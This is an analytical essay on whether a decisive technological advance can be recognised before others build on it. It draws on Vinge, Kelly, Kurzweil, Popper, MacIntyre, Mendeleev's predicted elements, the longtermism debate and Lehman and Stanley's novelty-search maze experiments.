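# Can the decisive technological advance be recognised before it is built upon?

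## What the claim says and where it comes from

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology produces minds more capable than human ones, after which progress exceeds human understanding. The idea goes back to remarks by the mathematician John von Neumann in the 1950s and a 1965 paper by the statistician I. J. Good, who described a machine clever enough to design better machines. Its best-known statement is *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), which Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, wrote for a NASA-sponsored symposium.

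Discussions of the Singularity often include the claim that nobody can identify beforehand the invention or discovery on which the great change will depend (the *decisive advance*), and that its importance becomes clear only after other people have built on it. If this is right, it limits any long-range forecast of technology, whether or not a Singularity ever comes. It also limits preparation, since a government can hardly watch for something it cannot recognise.

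### The unexpected trigger

Vinge argues that humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection, which tests possibilities by producing them, because humans can try them out in their heads. A greater-than-human intelligence would be faster still, and would create even more intelligent successors at shorter and shorter intervals. Vinge therefore expects the change to come faster than any earlier technical revolution. He adds that the event that sets it off "will likely be unexpected", perhaps even to the researchers involved, and imagines them protesting that all their previous models were catatonic and that they were just tweaking some parameters.

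The 1993 paper does not really argue for this. Speed explains why the world would get little warning once the process had begun, but not why the people running the experiment should be surprised. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) described a "hard takeoff", a transition that takes perhaps less than 100 hours and has no obvious precursors, or only the kind that precede an avalanche or an earthquake. In a 2008 essay, quoted in Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum*, Vinge described a research group trying the possible settings of its general theory until one experiment succeeds and transforms the world within hours. The avalanche comparison comes closest to explaining the surprise, because skiers can know that a slope carries too much snow without knowing which disturbance will release it.

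Vinge's 1993 paper lists symptoms that the Singularity is approaching, including machines taking over higher and higher levels of work, and radical ideas becoming commonplace in months where they once took decades. *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007) lists signs that it is not coming: ever more spectacular failures of large software projects, then falling demand for better hardware because nobody knows how to use it. These signs are evidence about whether the change is coming, but not about which laboratory will produce it.

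In a hard takeoff, almost no one could miss the decisive advance once it had happened, because the world would look different within the week. In Vinge's slower scenarios, an invention can exist for years without anyone seeing what it is. Vinge noted in the 1993 paper that people who build networks and better computer interfaces are amplifying human intelligence, though most of them do not think of their work that way. In *Singularity*, a message to a mailing list, Vinge (1998) warned that such research "can sneak up on us". For planning purposes, he grouped a Singularity that nobody can recognise with one that never happens. In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) wrote that hundreds of thousands of serious researchers were working on the various routes to a Singularity, many of them unaware that they were part of the effort.

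### Kelly and Kurzweil on the view from inside

In 2006, the technology writer Kevin Kelly reached a stronger conclusion through different reasoning. *The Singularity Is Always Near*, on Kelly's site The Technium, argues that nobody can perceive a transition of this kind from within it. Kelly reposted the essay in 2026 with a note saying that the Singularity will always appear to be about to happen, even if the shift has already passed. Kelly also doubts that human minds are the type that can build a mind able to build a better one, but that is an objection to the Singularity itself. Two of the essay's arguments concern foresight.

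One is about charts of exponential growth, which have the same shape wherever they end. If a quantity starts at A and doubles every d years, its value after t years is A × 2^(t/d), and ending the chart s years later only multiplies the final value by 2^(s/d). Once rescaled to fit the page, the chart again shows a long flat stretch and then a steep rise at the right-hand edge. Someone who takes that rise for a coming event will find it near in any year. Kelly finds the same illusion in Countdown to Singularity, a chart by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose book *The Singularity Is Near* had come out the year before. The chart plots major events in the history of life and technology with logarithmic scales on both axes. The journalist Kevin Drum had extended its straight line to the present, which made the Singularity appear to be happening now. Kelly contends that a chart drawn in 1800 would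 have put it in 1800.

Kurzweil's (2006) *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* concedes more than its tone suggests. Kurzweil agreed that exponential growth is smooth and looks alike at every point, and that the Singularity is not a discrete event. He called Drum's extension "utterly invalid" because a straight line supports extrapolation only when the time axis is linear, and even then only while new techniques remain available to keep the growth going. A logarithmic scale of years before the present never reaches zero, so events seem to crowd up against the present whatever the date is. Kurzweil did not accept that smoothness makes the Singularity a mirage. The level of growth matters, and people can measure it. A doubling that interests a few thousand scientists when a network is small can transform society when the network is large.

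Kelly's argument from perception doesn't depend on charts, and Kurzweil's reply barely addresses it. Kelly suggests that a neuron would experience the growth from a few cells to an alert mind as a slow gathering of more neurons, because the mind exists only at a level the neuron can't access. He argues that language came to its first speakers in the same way, and that no cave dweller at a campfire could have told the others that they were all talking. The investor Esther Dyson offered Kelly a more familiar example, waking up, which makes sense to the sleeper only afterwards. Kelly expects that people in the middle of the next such change will find life ordinary and will slowly realise that they have new tools and have had them for a while.

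The argument depends heavily on these examples, which are unusual. A neuron has no concepts, and the first speakers had no words for discussing speech, whereas engineers have both and can also compare records of earlier inventions. The roboticist Hans Moravec also assumed that the change would be smooth, but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. In a 2008 interview published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban 2024), Vinge recalled that Moravec objected to the word "singularity" in 1982 because participants would find the transition smooth. Moravec intended to keep pace with the change and expected to understand what was happening. Kelly holds that gradual change hides the transition from participants, while Moravec held that it keeps the transition intelligible to them, and neither offers more than intuition in support.

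In the comments under the 2026 repost, a reader objected that a phase transition is a change in the rules, which can happen abruptly while the underlying quantity changes smoothly, as when steadily cooling water freezes. Kelly appears to have replied, accepting the point, admitting to having confused the two, and allowing that a phase transition could come "any day now". The charts therefore don't rule out a sudden change, but the objection doesn't affect the argument from perception.

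During 2026, people inside the AI industry began to say that they could see the transition while it was happening. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) reported Altman's remark in July that "we're now, like, in the singularity". In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok that the year had brought convincing evidence that the singularity had begun. His speech, published as *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026), cites AI work on long-standing mathematical problems, on drug candidates and on running laboratory equipment. Two days later the economist John Quiggin posted *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), whose subtitle likens superhuman AI to fusion power, 20 years away. In December Altman placed humanity "on the eve of the singularity", according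 to *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026), which is hard to reconcile with his July remark that it had already arrived.

Kelly's phrase "completely imperceptible" looks too strong after this. Clark points to results that anyone can inspect. But Sanders also notes that the Singularity has no agreed measurable threshold, and without one a correct sighting and a false alarm look alike at the time.

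### Three claims about foresight

The dispute between Vinge, Kelly and Kurzweil involves at least three propositions, which writers on the subject often treat as one.

The *content claim* is that nobody can know what an invention consists of before someone makes it, because describing it fully would already be inventing it. The philosopher Karl Popper turned this idea into a formal argument. Vinge's researchers are in this position, since they have a general theory but cannot tell which setting of it will work. The *importance claim* is that even when an invention exists and people can examine it, perhaps even use it, nobody can see how much it matters until others have built on it. Kelly's campfire illustrates this. The *aftermath claim* is that nobody can foresee the world after the change.

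Vinge has made both a stronger and a weaker version of the aftermath claim. In the 2007 talk, he said that later events are as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm. In the 1998 message, he claimed only that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. The message was part of a debate that the economist Robin Hanson ran on the concept, for which he invited comments from 34 people and received them from thirteen (*A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). During the debate, Hanson (1998) accepted in *Singularity* that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". Kurzweil's view is close to the weaker version. He takes the metaphor to refer to the event horizon of a black hole, which is difficult to see past, though one can still reason about what lies beyond it.

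The importance claim is the main subject, partly because it can be tested against evidence. The inventions exist, people expressed opinions of them at the time, and many of the records survive. The other two claims bear on it because an advance's importance depends on the later inventions it makes possible and on how it changes people's lives. According to the content claim, nobody can describe those inventions yet. According to the aftermath claim, nobody can foresee the effects on people's lives if the change is deep enough.

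Accepting both does not commit someone to the importance claim. A person can see that a new device is cheap, general and improving fast, or that it removes an obstacle that had stalled many projects, and judge on those grounds that a great deal will come of it without knowing what. How often such judgements are right is an empirical question.

### What a forecast can state

A forecaster can predict *that* an advance will come, *when* it will come, *which* advance it will be, and *what* will follow from it. The forecaster can be right about one of these and very wrong about another, as happened with the Internet.

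Kurzweil recalls that the Arpanet, the research network from which the Internet grew, once doubled its 10,000 nodes within a year, and that two further doublings brought it to 80,000. A forecaster who saw the first doubling and assumed that the network would keep doubling every year would have predicted about 10 million nodes a decade after it had 10,000, because ten doublings multiply a number by 1,024. By Kurzweil's figures, that is about what happened. This method, *trend extrapolation*, projects a measured quantity forward at its past rate of change without naming the inventions that will keep it going. Here it would have given a good answer to *that* and *when*.

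A forecast of millions of connected computers would not have identified *which* technology would connect them. It would have come true just as well if the traffic had run over commercial online services, or over a system like Minitel, the French telephone company's network of home terminals. A forecast of the number of nodes also would not have predicted *what follows*, such as search engines, online shops or social media. Jim Fruchterman, an engineer who worked on early text-recognition machines, thought this pattern was general. He told IEEE Spectrum for *The Singularity* (2008) that futurists do much better at projecting simple measures such as Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, than at projecting changes in society. That is his impression from experience and is not based on a count of forecasts.

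Vinge's 1993 paper got a different part right, namely which technology would matter. Written when the web was still a novelty, it names the Internet, calls its power "vastly underestimated", and suggests that it might bring on the Singularity before anything else. Vinge expected the result to be a kind of group mind combining people and machines, and gave the Usenet discussion groups that helped system administrators as an early case. The paper doesn't mention the advertising and shopping that came to pay for much of the network.

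The importance claim counts most directly against forecasts of *which* advance will be decisive. Someone could accept it and still forecast *that* such an advance will come and *when*. Vinge does this, giving a range of dates and treating the number of possible routes as a reason for confidence.

### What would count as recognition

Vinge's remark about the Internet looks like a counterexample to the importance claim, but whether it is one depends on what counts as recognition. A usable definition has to specify who must recognise the advance, how early, among how many candidates, and how many false alarms are acceptable.

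An inventor's enthusiasm is poor evidence, because most inventors have high hopes for most of what they make. A stricter standard would require informed people with no stake in the work to say that it will matter, or people who control money to act as if it will. The time between an advance first existing and informed people seeing its importance is the *recognition lag*. To count against the importance claim, recognition has to come before others have built much on the advance. Vinge's praise of the Internet came more than twenty years after the Arpanet began, when people had already built a good deal on it. The deadline for preparation is different and depends on how long preparing takes. In a takeoff of 100 hours, a recognition lag of one day would be very short but still of little use for preparation.

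The Internet is the last of seven projects in Vinge's first list of promising work on amplifying intelligence. Another item, access to computers and networks without sitting in one spot, fairly describes the smartphone. A third, allowing teams of humans and computers into chess tournaments, had much less impact. The list is good on the whole, but it is hard to judge how good without knowing how many other projects someone might have included in 1993 and how many of those succeeded.

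That missing number is the *base rate*, which is how often an outcome occurs among all the candidates before any selection. If 10 of 1,000 lines of research will prove decisive, the base rate is 1 per cent. A method that flags 50 lines and catches 5 of the 10 is right one time in ten, which is ten times better than picking at random. It also misses half the decisive advances and raises 45 false alarms. This might satisfy a funder who can spread small grants over all 50, but it would not satisfy a regulator who has to restrict whatever the method flags.

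Praising Vinge's list today is also an informal *retrospective test*, which tries a prediction method on past cases whose outcomes its designers could already know. People look up what was said about the Internet in 1993 because it succeeded, and they ignore equally confident remarks about projects that went nowhere. *Hindsight bias*, the tendency to judge an event as more foreseeable once its outcome is known, also distorts the test. Retrospective tests are still useful because they are quick and there are many past cases to try, but they tend to make the method look better than it is.

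In a *prospective test*, the forecaster fixes both the prediction and the scoring rule before anyone can know the outcome. Vinge gave dates for the Singularity in advance, but without an agreed threshold for what counts as one, two honest judges could score them differently. Prospective tests are also slow, since an advance may take twenty years to show its importance.

These requirements are needed because people can pick a decisive advance early by luck. Suppose that 1,000 people each choose one of 1,000 lines of research at random. The chance that at least one of them picks any given decisive advance is 1 − (999/1,000)^1,000, or about 63 per cent. So even if nobody had any foresight, a historian who searched widely enough would find, for most great inventions, someone who had picked them early.

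## The logical argument that future knowledge cannot be predicted

Of the three claims about foresight, the content claim comes closest to having a proof. Karl Popper, the Austrian-born philosopher of science, outlined one in 1957 in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. His target was political. By *historicism* Popper meant the view that the social sciences exist mainly to predict history, and that they can do so by finding the laws or trends beneath it. He dedicated the book to the victims of the fascist and communist belief in "Inexorable Laws of Historical Destiny". In the preface, which the Spanish edition, *La miseria del historicismo* (Popper, 1972), reprints, Popper admitted that the book had shown only that historicism is a barren method. He had found the actual refutation later. It has five steps:

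1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of human history.
2. We cannot predict, by rational or scientific methods, how our scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore we cannot predict the future course of human history.
4. Therefore there can be no theoretical history, meaning a science of historical development that supports predictions in the way theoretical physics does.
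5. Therefore historicism has an aim that nobody can achieve, and it collapses.

*Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) illustrates the move to step 3 with the example of Thomas Malthus. Malthus reasoned from the resources and population trends of his day that mass starvation would become inevitable. He could not have known what people would later learn about growing food and limiting births, and his prediction failed.

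The argument depends almost entirely on step 2. Popper thought this step convincing in itself, because if knowledge really grows, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post by naimisha_forest, gives a more recent example. Anyone in 1957 who had a clear idea of the Internet and how it would work would have made it part of the knowledge of 1957. The words "and how it would work" matter because a person can have a fair idea of what a network would be for without knowing how to build one.

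### The formal version

Popper accepted that this reasoning, though sound, was not a logical proof. He had published a proof in 1950 but grew dissatisfied with it. He published a longer one in 1982 in *The Open Universe*, where he credited the technique to a communication from the mathematician Alan Turing. He concluded that no scientific predictor, human or machine, "can possibly predict, by scientific methods, its own future results".

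Suppose a computer is due to finish a calculation at noon tomorrow. To predict today what it will print, the computer has to obtain the answer today. It might run the whole calculation early or find a shortcut, but either way the answer becomes one of today's results. Popper said that an attempt at such a prediction can succeed only after the event, when the prediction has become a retrodiction.

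A second, faster computer could print the answer before the first one does. Popper dealt with this by treating the two as one larger predictor. The pair has the answer as soon as the faster machine produces it, so the pair cannot predict that answer in advance. The same holds for a "society" of predictors of any size, so Popper concluded that no society can scientifically predict its own future states of knowledge.

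The argument seems sound, but it rules out less than it appears to. A computer multiplying two 100-digit numbers, one ending in 4 and the other in 7, cannot give the product before working it out, but it can immediately report that the product will end in 8, that it will have 199 or 200 digits, and roughly how long the calculation will take. These are true statements about a future result, and some are useful. Popper granted that his argument was rather formal and that readers who accepted its logic might still suspect it had no real importance.

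### MacIntyre's wheel

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gave the argument a more memorable form in chapter 8 of *After Virtue* (1981), where he attacks managers and civil servants for claiming a predictive expertise that he thinks nobody has. In his example, one person in the Old Stone Age tells another that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first speaker describes a rim, spokes, a hub and perhaps an axle, then realises, aghast, that nobody is going to invent the wheel now, because the speaker has just done so.

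MacIntyre credits the example to Popper and generalises it. To predict an invention one must say what it is, so nobody can predict an invention that consists essentially in a radically new concept. He includes "radically" to allow for early forecasts of flight. Anyone familiar with birds and machines can combine the two concepts, so the flying machine was new but not radically new. He also excludes predictions made without rational grounds. Jules Verne may have predicted submarines, but only in the way the legendary prophetess Mother Shipton predicted aeroplanes.

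This point is weak because MacIntyre gives no test for telling a new combination from a radically new concept. People in the Old Stone Age had presumably seen logs roll, and a wheel could be described as a slice of log on a stick. Without a test, a defender can reclassify any invention that somebody did predict as a mere combination. The example also treats describing a device as the same thing as making one that works. Someone can describe spokes without knowing how to joint them so that they carry a load, and in most engineering, solving problems like that takes most of the time.

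MacIntyre's separate argument about mathematics doesn't hold. He imagines a program that uses the present state of a field and the talents of its mathematicians to name some unproved statements that someone will prove within ten years. He argues that it would have to contain a general procedure for identifying provable statements, which the logician Alonzo Church had shown to be impossible for any system rich enough to express arithmetic. But Church's theorem excludes only a procedure that sorts every statement correctly, and this program has to be right about only some. A program could even, in principle, list every proof up to a given length, along with the statement each one proves. It would then have found the proofs itself, which leads back to Popper's point that the sure way to predict a discovery in full is to make it.

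MacIntyre names three other sources of unpredictability. First, people cannot predict their own actions when these depend on decisions they haven't made yet, and because each person's decisions affect other people's, those become harder to predict too. Second, social life resembles a game in which the players try to predict one another's predictions while hiding their own plans, often with several games in progress at once and no fixed list of players. Third, accidents can change events, as when William III died after his horse stumbled on a molehill.

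None of these requires a world without fixed causes. MacIntyre imagines computers whose every electrical movement has a mechanical explanation and argues that they couldn't predict their own radical innovations either. Popper's formal argument covers calculating machines, so it doesn't depend on his indeterminism, the belief that the world is more like a cloud than a clock. McDonough, however, traces step 2 to that belief.

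MacIntyre's example of a board game about the Battle of Gettysburg also bears on the importance claim. A moderately good player can win with the Confederate side, although Robert E. Lee, presumably a far better general, lost. The player knows from the start which units will take part and where the fighting will stop. Lee did not know that he was about to fight the Battle of Gettysburg, because only the outcome defined the episode. Similarly, a historian who wonders how people could have overlooked a great invention already knows how events turned out, which people at the time did not.

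MacIntyre also insists that much of social life is predictable, because people keep to timetables and guess one another's expectations surprisingly well. He cites an experiment in which the economist Thomas Schelling told a hundred people to meet a stranger in Manhattan without arranging a time or place. More than eighty chose noon under the clock at Grand Central Station. MacIntyre also points to dependable statistical regularities, including one in discovery, where an early solution to a well-defined problem becomes more likely if more qualified scientists work on it.

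### How far the argument reaches

An example from MacIntyre's discussion of decisions helps to mark the limits of the argument by showing that someone can predict an action under one description but not under another. A chess player knows from experience that he and his identical twin always make the same move in the same endgame position. Somebody tells him that his brother faced this position yesterday. The player can now predict that he will make the move his brother made, but he still can't predict that he will move the knight.

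Forecasts of inventions are similar. "A machine that carries people through the air" and a set of working drawings may describe the same aircraft, but only someone who has solved the problem can supply the drawings. Rescher (2012) likewise holds that we can in principle predict that somebody will make a certain discovery, but not its details. He connects this with a general trade-off between how detailed a claim is and how secure it is. For example, we may be quite sure that a tree is between 20 and 30 feet tall, and surer still that it is between 15 and 35.

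The argument therefore doesn't rule out forecasting that an advance will come, provided the forecast describes the advance by its function. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* mentions people at the start of the twentieth century who predicted television without understanding how to make a television set. One can also forecast that an advance will never come. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* notes that the law of conservation of energy can be expressed as the statement that there is no perpetual motion machine. A patent examiner who relies on this law is forecasting that no future inventor will build one, and doesn't need to see their designs first. The law could turn out to be wrong, but that is an ordinary risk of error, unrelated to self-prediction.

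A forecaster can also estimate when an advance will happen without knowing how it will work, using the number of people working on the problem or the past growth of some measured quantity. Popper's argument is still a reason for wide margins of error, because the time a problem takes may depend on an idea that nobody has had yet.

The argument's bearing on *which* advance will be decisive depends on whether the candidates already exist. If the decisive advance rests on a concept that nobody possesses, a forecaster choosing among known lines of research will miss it, however good their judgement. Once the candidates are being built in laboratories and described in journals, the argument doesn't rule out an informed person choosing the right one. Vinge's research group is an intermediate case, because it can list the possible settings of its theory but can't pick out the one that works.

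The argument is strongest against forecasts of what an invention will lead to, because that includes later inventions. MacIntyre's example is the theorem that Turing proved in the 1930s, which underlies much of computing science. He argues that since nobody could rationally have predicted the proof, nobody could have predicted the computing work that depended on it. This is persuasive for forecasts made before the theorem. But once Turing had published it, readers had his concept of a universal computing machine and could have asked what such a machine would be good for. Logic can't settle whether mathematicians and engineers in the 1930s and 1940s did so.

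Rescher moves directly from the content claim to the importance claim. He writes that the more important an innovation is, the less predictable it is, because its unpredictability is a key component of its importance. If unpredictability is part of what importance means, no historical case could count against the claim. But people who have to prepare for an invention need to know how much will come to depend on it, which may or may not correlate with how much it surprised everyone.

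### Mendeleev's gaps

The periodic table is the best counterexample to the idea that no discovery can be predicted. In 1869 the Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev arranged the known elements mainly by atomic weight, so that elements with similar chemistry fell into the same groups. He had to leave gaps to keep the pattern, and in 1871 he predicted in detail the properties of the elements that would fill three of them.

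Mendeleev predicted that the gap below aluminium would be filled by an element with an atomic weight of about 68 and a density of about 5.9 grams per cubic centimetre. The French chemist Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran discovered gallium in 1875 while studying the spectra of minerals, without being guided by Mendeleev's prediction. Its atomic weight is 69.7. Lecoq first measured its density as 4.7, and Mendeleev responded that the figure ought to be about 5.9. Lecoq purified his sample, measured again, and got 5.9. Scandium filled another gap in 1879, and germanium filled the third in 1886. Mendeleev had predicted an atomic weight of 72 and a density of 5.5 for germanium, and the actual values are 72.6 and 5.3.

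So one person can predict what another will discover, and in this case the predictor had a more accurate value for one property of the discovery than the discoverer did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case in astronomy. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier independently worked out from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus that another planet must exist and where it should be. Johann Galle then found the planet, Neptune, from the Berlin observatory.

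When Mendeleev's table came up in an online debate over Popper's argument, a defender of the argument replied that Mendeleev's real discovery was the periodic pattern, and that the elements found later merely conformed to it. The opponent complained that every successful prediction seemed to get the answer "that's not what I mean by discovery". The defender was right that Mendeleev's foresight came from the pattern. Mendeleev had no access to the chemistry of 1875, but some of it followed from the pattern he had found. Gallium was still a discovery, though, since nobody before Lecoq had seen its spectrum or held a piece of it. The case shows that present knowledge can imply a good deal about things nobody has found yet. How much it implies will vary between fields, and we can't work that out by defining "discovery".

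Mendeleev's table left no gap for the noble gases, a group of elements that chemists began to find with argon in 1894. Nothing in the pattern he had found suggested that such a group existed, and he suspected at first that argon was a form of nitrogen. He did predict germanium, which he described in 1871, but he did not predict when it would be found or what it would lead to. Physicists at Bell Labs used it to make the first transistor in 1947, 76 years after his description.

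### Objections to the premises

In the preface, Popper says his argument rules out predicting historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence them. He allows that economists, for example, can test their theories by predicting that certain developments will occur under certain conditions.

Popper distinguished conditional from unconditional predictions more fully elsewhere, as the Stanford Encyclopedia explains. Scientific predictions are typically conditional, such as "if X takes place, then Y will take place". Astronomers can use them to forecast an eclipse unconditionally because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself, but modern society is not such a system. Popper also separated laws, which hold universally, from trends, which may reverse when the conditions behind them change. He accepted that trends exist and that observing them can be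 useful, but denied that they can support unconditional predictions.

Mises Wire attacks step 2 more directly, arguing that it is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later and don't know now, then nobody knows it now. The article compares this to a professor who tells students they won't know the answers to some exam questions, because nobody can know an answer they don't know. The professor's reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any questions the students can't answer. In the same way, Popper's logic doesn't show that people will ever learn anything unexpected.

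This objection is correct, but it weakens the argument only slightly. Popper put the point conditionally (*if* knowledge grows), and the evidence that knowledge has grown in unexpected ways is overwhelming. The article expects this to continue. But Popper can't claim to have "strictly logical reasons", because the argument also needs a fact about the world. The same article has a better objection to step 3. Even if nobody can know every important development in advance, somebody might know one, and one is enough for a Marxist if it is the end of capitalism.

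McDonough points out a slip in the argument: step 1 is about *human* knowledge, but step 2 is about *scientific* knowledge. If there were another kind of knowledge that science could not upset, step 3 would not follow. He therefore thinks the argument defeats Karl Marx, who claimed to have a science of history, but not Oswald Spengler, the author of *The Decline of the West*, who claimed an intuitive sense of a culture's destiny. The logical point is fair but of little help to forecasters, because McDonough gives no way to tell a sound intuition of destiny from an unsound one. His discussion of Marx is more useful. Marx's published account of capitalism's weaknesses gave capitalists knowledge they could use to correct them, and so helped to defeat his own forecast.

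Other critics doubted that the argument refuted a view anyone held. The philosopher Herbert Marcuse, reviewing the book in *Notes on the Problem of Historical Laws* (Marcuse, 1959), often could not tell who had held the theories Popper was attacking, and thought the announced collapse of historicism "somehow premature". In the most sympathetic treatment, published in *Synthese* in 2004, Eerik Lagerspetz reconstructs the argument and defends it against several critics, but concludes that it rests on a weak form of historicism itself. Step 1 shows why, since it is a general statement about what drives history and must be true of the future as well as the past for Popper's argument to work.

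### The dispute over longtermism

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in our choices, and strong longtermism holds that they should dominate. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill are its best-known academic defenders. Vaden Masrani, then a graduate student in machine learning at the University of British Columbia, used the argument in Popper's preface against them in *A case against strong longtermism* (Masrani). A companion critique by his podcast partner, *Strong Longtermism, Irrefutability, and Moral Progress*, followed in December 2020.

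Max Daniel of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute wrote the replies that Masrani took as representative. Daniel observed that astronomers and climate scientists make long-range predictions, so the question is whether longtermism needs predictions that nobody can make. He asked why longtermists couldn't rely on the kind of conditional forecast that Popper accepted, such as that if Moore's law continues, a computer with the power of a brain will cost a certain amount by a certain year. Daniel held that forecasting dangerous AI is harder than forecasting the climate of 2100 but not different in kind. He added that it would be odd to ignore the less certain risk, because a good forecast of warming by 2100 is of little use if an AI system kills everyone in 2050.

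The last part of the series, *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* (Masrani), answers that climate science and AI forecasting differ in kind, because climate science uses physical laws, which hold always and everywhere, while AI forecasts use trends, which stop. Astronomers can expect Halley's Comet in 2061 because of physical laws. A parent mistakes a trend for a law if they see a child grow one foot in its first year and two in its second, and so expect it to be fifty feet tall at fifty.

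The contrast is not as sharp as Masrani's argument requires. Warming by 2100 depends on emissions, which depend on policy and on energy technologies that people have yet to invent, so a forecast of it combines physical laws with guesses about human conduct. Masrani partly concedes this later in the same post. Following the statistician Nate Silver's criticisms, he calls many climate predictions over eighty or a hundred years, the kind Daniel used for his comparison, basically meaningless.

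Masrani's objection is stronger against the very large numbers. A revised version of Greaves and MacAskill's paper sets out six scenarios and multiplies the centuries that civilisation will last by the number of lives per century. The lowest figure, for life on Earth, is 10⁴ × 10¹⁰ = 10¹⁴ future lives. The highest, for digital minds spread across the Milky Way, is 10¹¹ × 10³⁴ = 10⁴⁵. The two differ by a factor of 10³¹, mostly because of technologies that nobody has invented. These are forecasts of *what follows* over millions of years, so Popper's argument applies fully, and Masrani objects that all six scenarios make the same mistake.

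A longtermist doesn't need those figures to want to prevent human extinction. Extinction would end everything people might otherwise go on to do, and this conditional claim doesn't require describing any future discovery. The figures matter when someone uses them to rank a small reduction in extinction risk above, for example, buying bed nets against malaria. Greaves replies that ordinary charity also has unknown far-future effects, so uncertainty may favour work on extinction, whose effects she thinks we understand better. Masrani calls this circular because it assumes that longtermists can foresee the effects of the work they already favour. Another reply, *Thoughts on "A case against strong longtermism" (Masrani)*, objects that Masrani treats Greaves and MacAskill's tentative examples as if they followed necessarily from the moral view. If so, refuting a forecast discredits one application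 of longtermism but not the principle.

Masrani considers some predictions reasonable, such as that the sun will not explode tomorrow, and others completely nonsensical, such as that "we will have AGI in the next 50 years". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a human's. Popper's argument does not support the second judgement, because the AGI forecast gives only what the technology will do and roughly when it will arrive, not what knowledge will make it possible.

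A mathematician could have predicted the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and its general method, years before anyone could write it. Around 1637 Pierre de Fermat claimed to have proved that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, but no such proof of his survives. For three centuries there was little basis for predicting that someone would prove the theorem, because it might have been false. In 1986 Kenneth Ribet showed that it would follow from a conjecture about elliptic curves, a much-studied class of equations. Many specialists thought the conjecture out of reach, but a mathematician who then predicted a proof by way of elliptic curves within ten years would have been right. Andrew Wiles completed one in 1994 with help from Richard Taylor. In 1986 that forecast would have been a good reason to start learning about elliptic curves.

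## Experiments on search and on judging ideas before they are built

Popper's argument leaves open whether informed people can pick the right candidate once it exists. History runs only once, but an experimenter can repeat the same search many times from the same start, or pay someone to carry out an idea after experts have rated it. These experiments involve nothing as large as a decisive advance, but they can show whether closeness to a goal predicts what will lead to it, and how well people judge ideas before seeing the results.

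### A maze that punishes heading for the exit

Evolutionary algorithms generate many candidate solutions, score each one, let the best reproduce with small random changes, and repeat. The score usually measures how close a candidate comes to the goal. The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley argued in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011) that such scores often fail on ambitious problems because they don't reward *stepping stones*, intermediate results that make later ones reachable but often don't resemble them. They give the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that grips harder when people pull their fingers apart. To get free, people must first push their fingers together, which looks like a step backwards.

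Their alternative, *novelty search*, rewards a candidate for doing something that earlier candidates have not done. They tested it on a simulated robot in a maze. The robot has six sensors that measure the distance to the nearest wall and four that show the direction of the exit, and a small artificial neural network turns the readings into movement. The search works like this:

1. Start with a population of 250 robots that have small, simple networks.
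2. Let each robot run for a fixed time and record where it stops.
3. Give each robot a novelty score, ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ). Here μ₁ to μₖ are the k stopping points nearest to the robot's own, taken from the current population and from an archive of earlier robots, and dist is the squared distance between two points. A robot that stops where few others have stopped gets a high score.
4. If the score exceeds a set threshold, add the robot to the archive, so that later robots gain little by stopping in the same place.
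5. Breed from the highest scorers, with random changes that can add new connections to the network, and go back to step 2.

The program checks whether a robot has reached the exit only to determine when to stop. For comparison, Lehman and Stanley ran the same program with an ordinary score, b − d, where d is the straight-line distance from the robot's stopping point to the exit and b is a constant that keeps the score positive. They also ran a version that picked the parents at random.

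In their hard maze, several dead ends lead towards the exit, while the correct route starts by leading away from it. A robot stuck behind a wall near the exit therefore scores higher than one that has started along the correct route. The table shows how many runs produced a robot that could solve each maze.

| Maze | Goal-directed | Novelty search | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium (40 runs each) | 40 | 40 | 21 |
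| Hard (40 runs each) | 3 | 39 | 4 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed (100 runs each) | 2 | 5 | not tried |

On the hard maze, goal-directed search, which rewarded closeness to the exit, worked no better than choosing parents at random. On the medium maze, goal-directed search and novelty search both succeeded in every run, but goal-directed search needed about three times as many trials (56,334 on average, against 18,274).

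Novelty search kept every robot that was sufficiently different, including the right stepping stones, without recognising which ones they were. Someone who valued each robot by its closeness to the exit would have thrown away the ancestors of the robots that later got out. This supports the importance claim, but only against that way of judging importance, and in a maze that Lehman and Stanley had designed to defeat it. Nobody knows in how many real problems closeness to the goal is similarly misleading.

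Novelty search depends heavily on its surroundings. Without the maze's outer walls, it almost always failed, because robots could earn novelty scores by wandering into empty space in slightly different directions. The method needs no goal, but someone still has to know roughly which differences matter. When Lehman and Stanley chose to compare robots only by their distance from the exit, and not by where they stopped, novelty search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs.

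Novelty search had a smaller advantage on a harder task, teaching a simulated two-legged robot to walk. Over 50 runs, its robots covered an average of 4.04 metres in 15 seconds, compared with 2.88 for goal-directed search. Many goal-directed runs settled on robots that lunged forward and fell. A lunge covers more ground than a clumsy first attempt at stepping, but it doesn't lead to walking.

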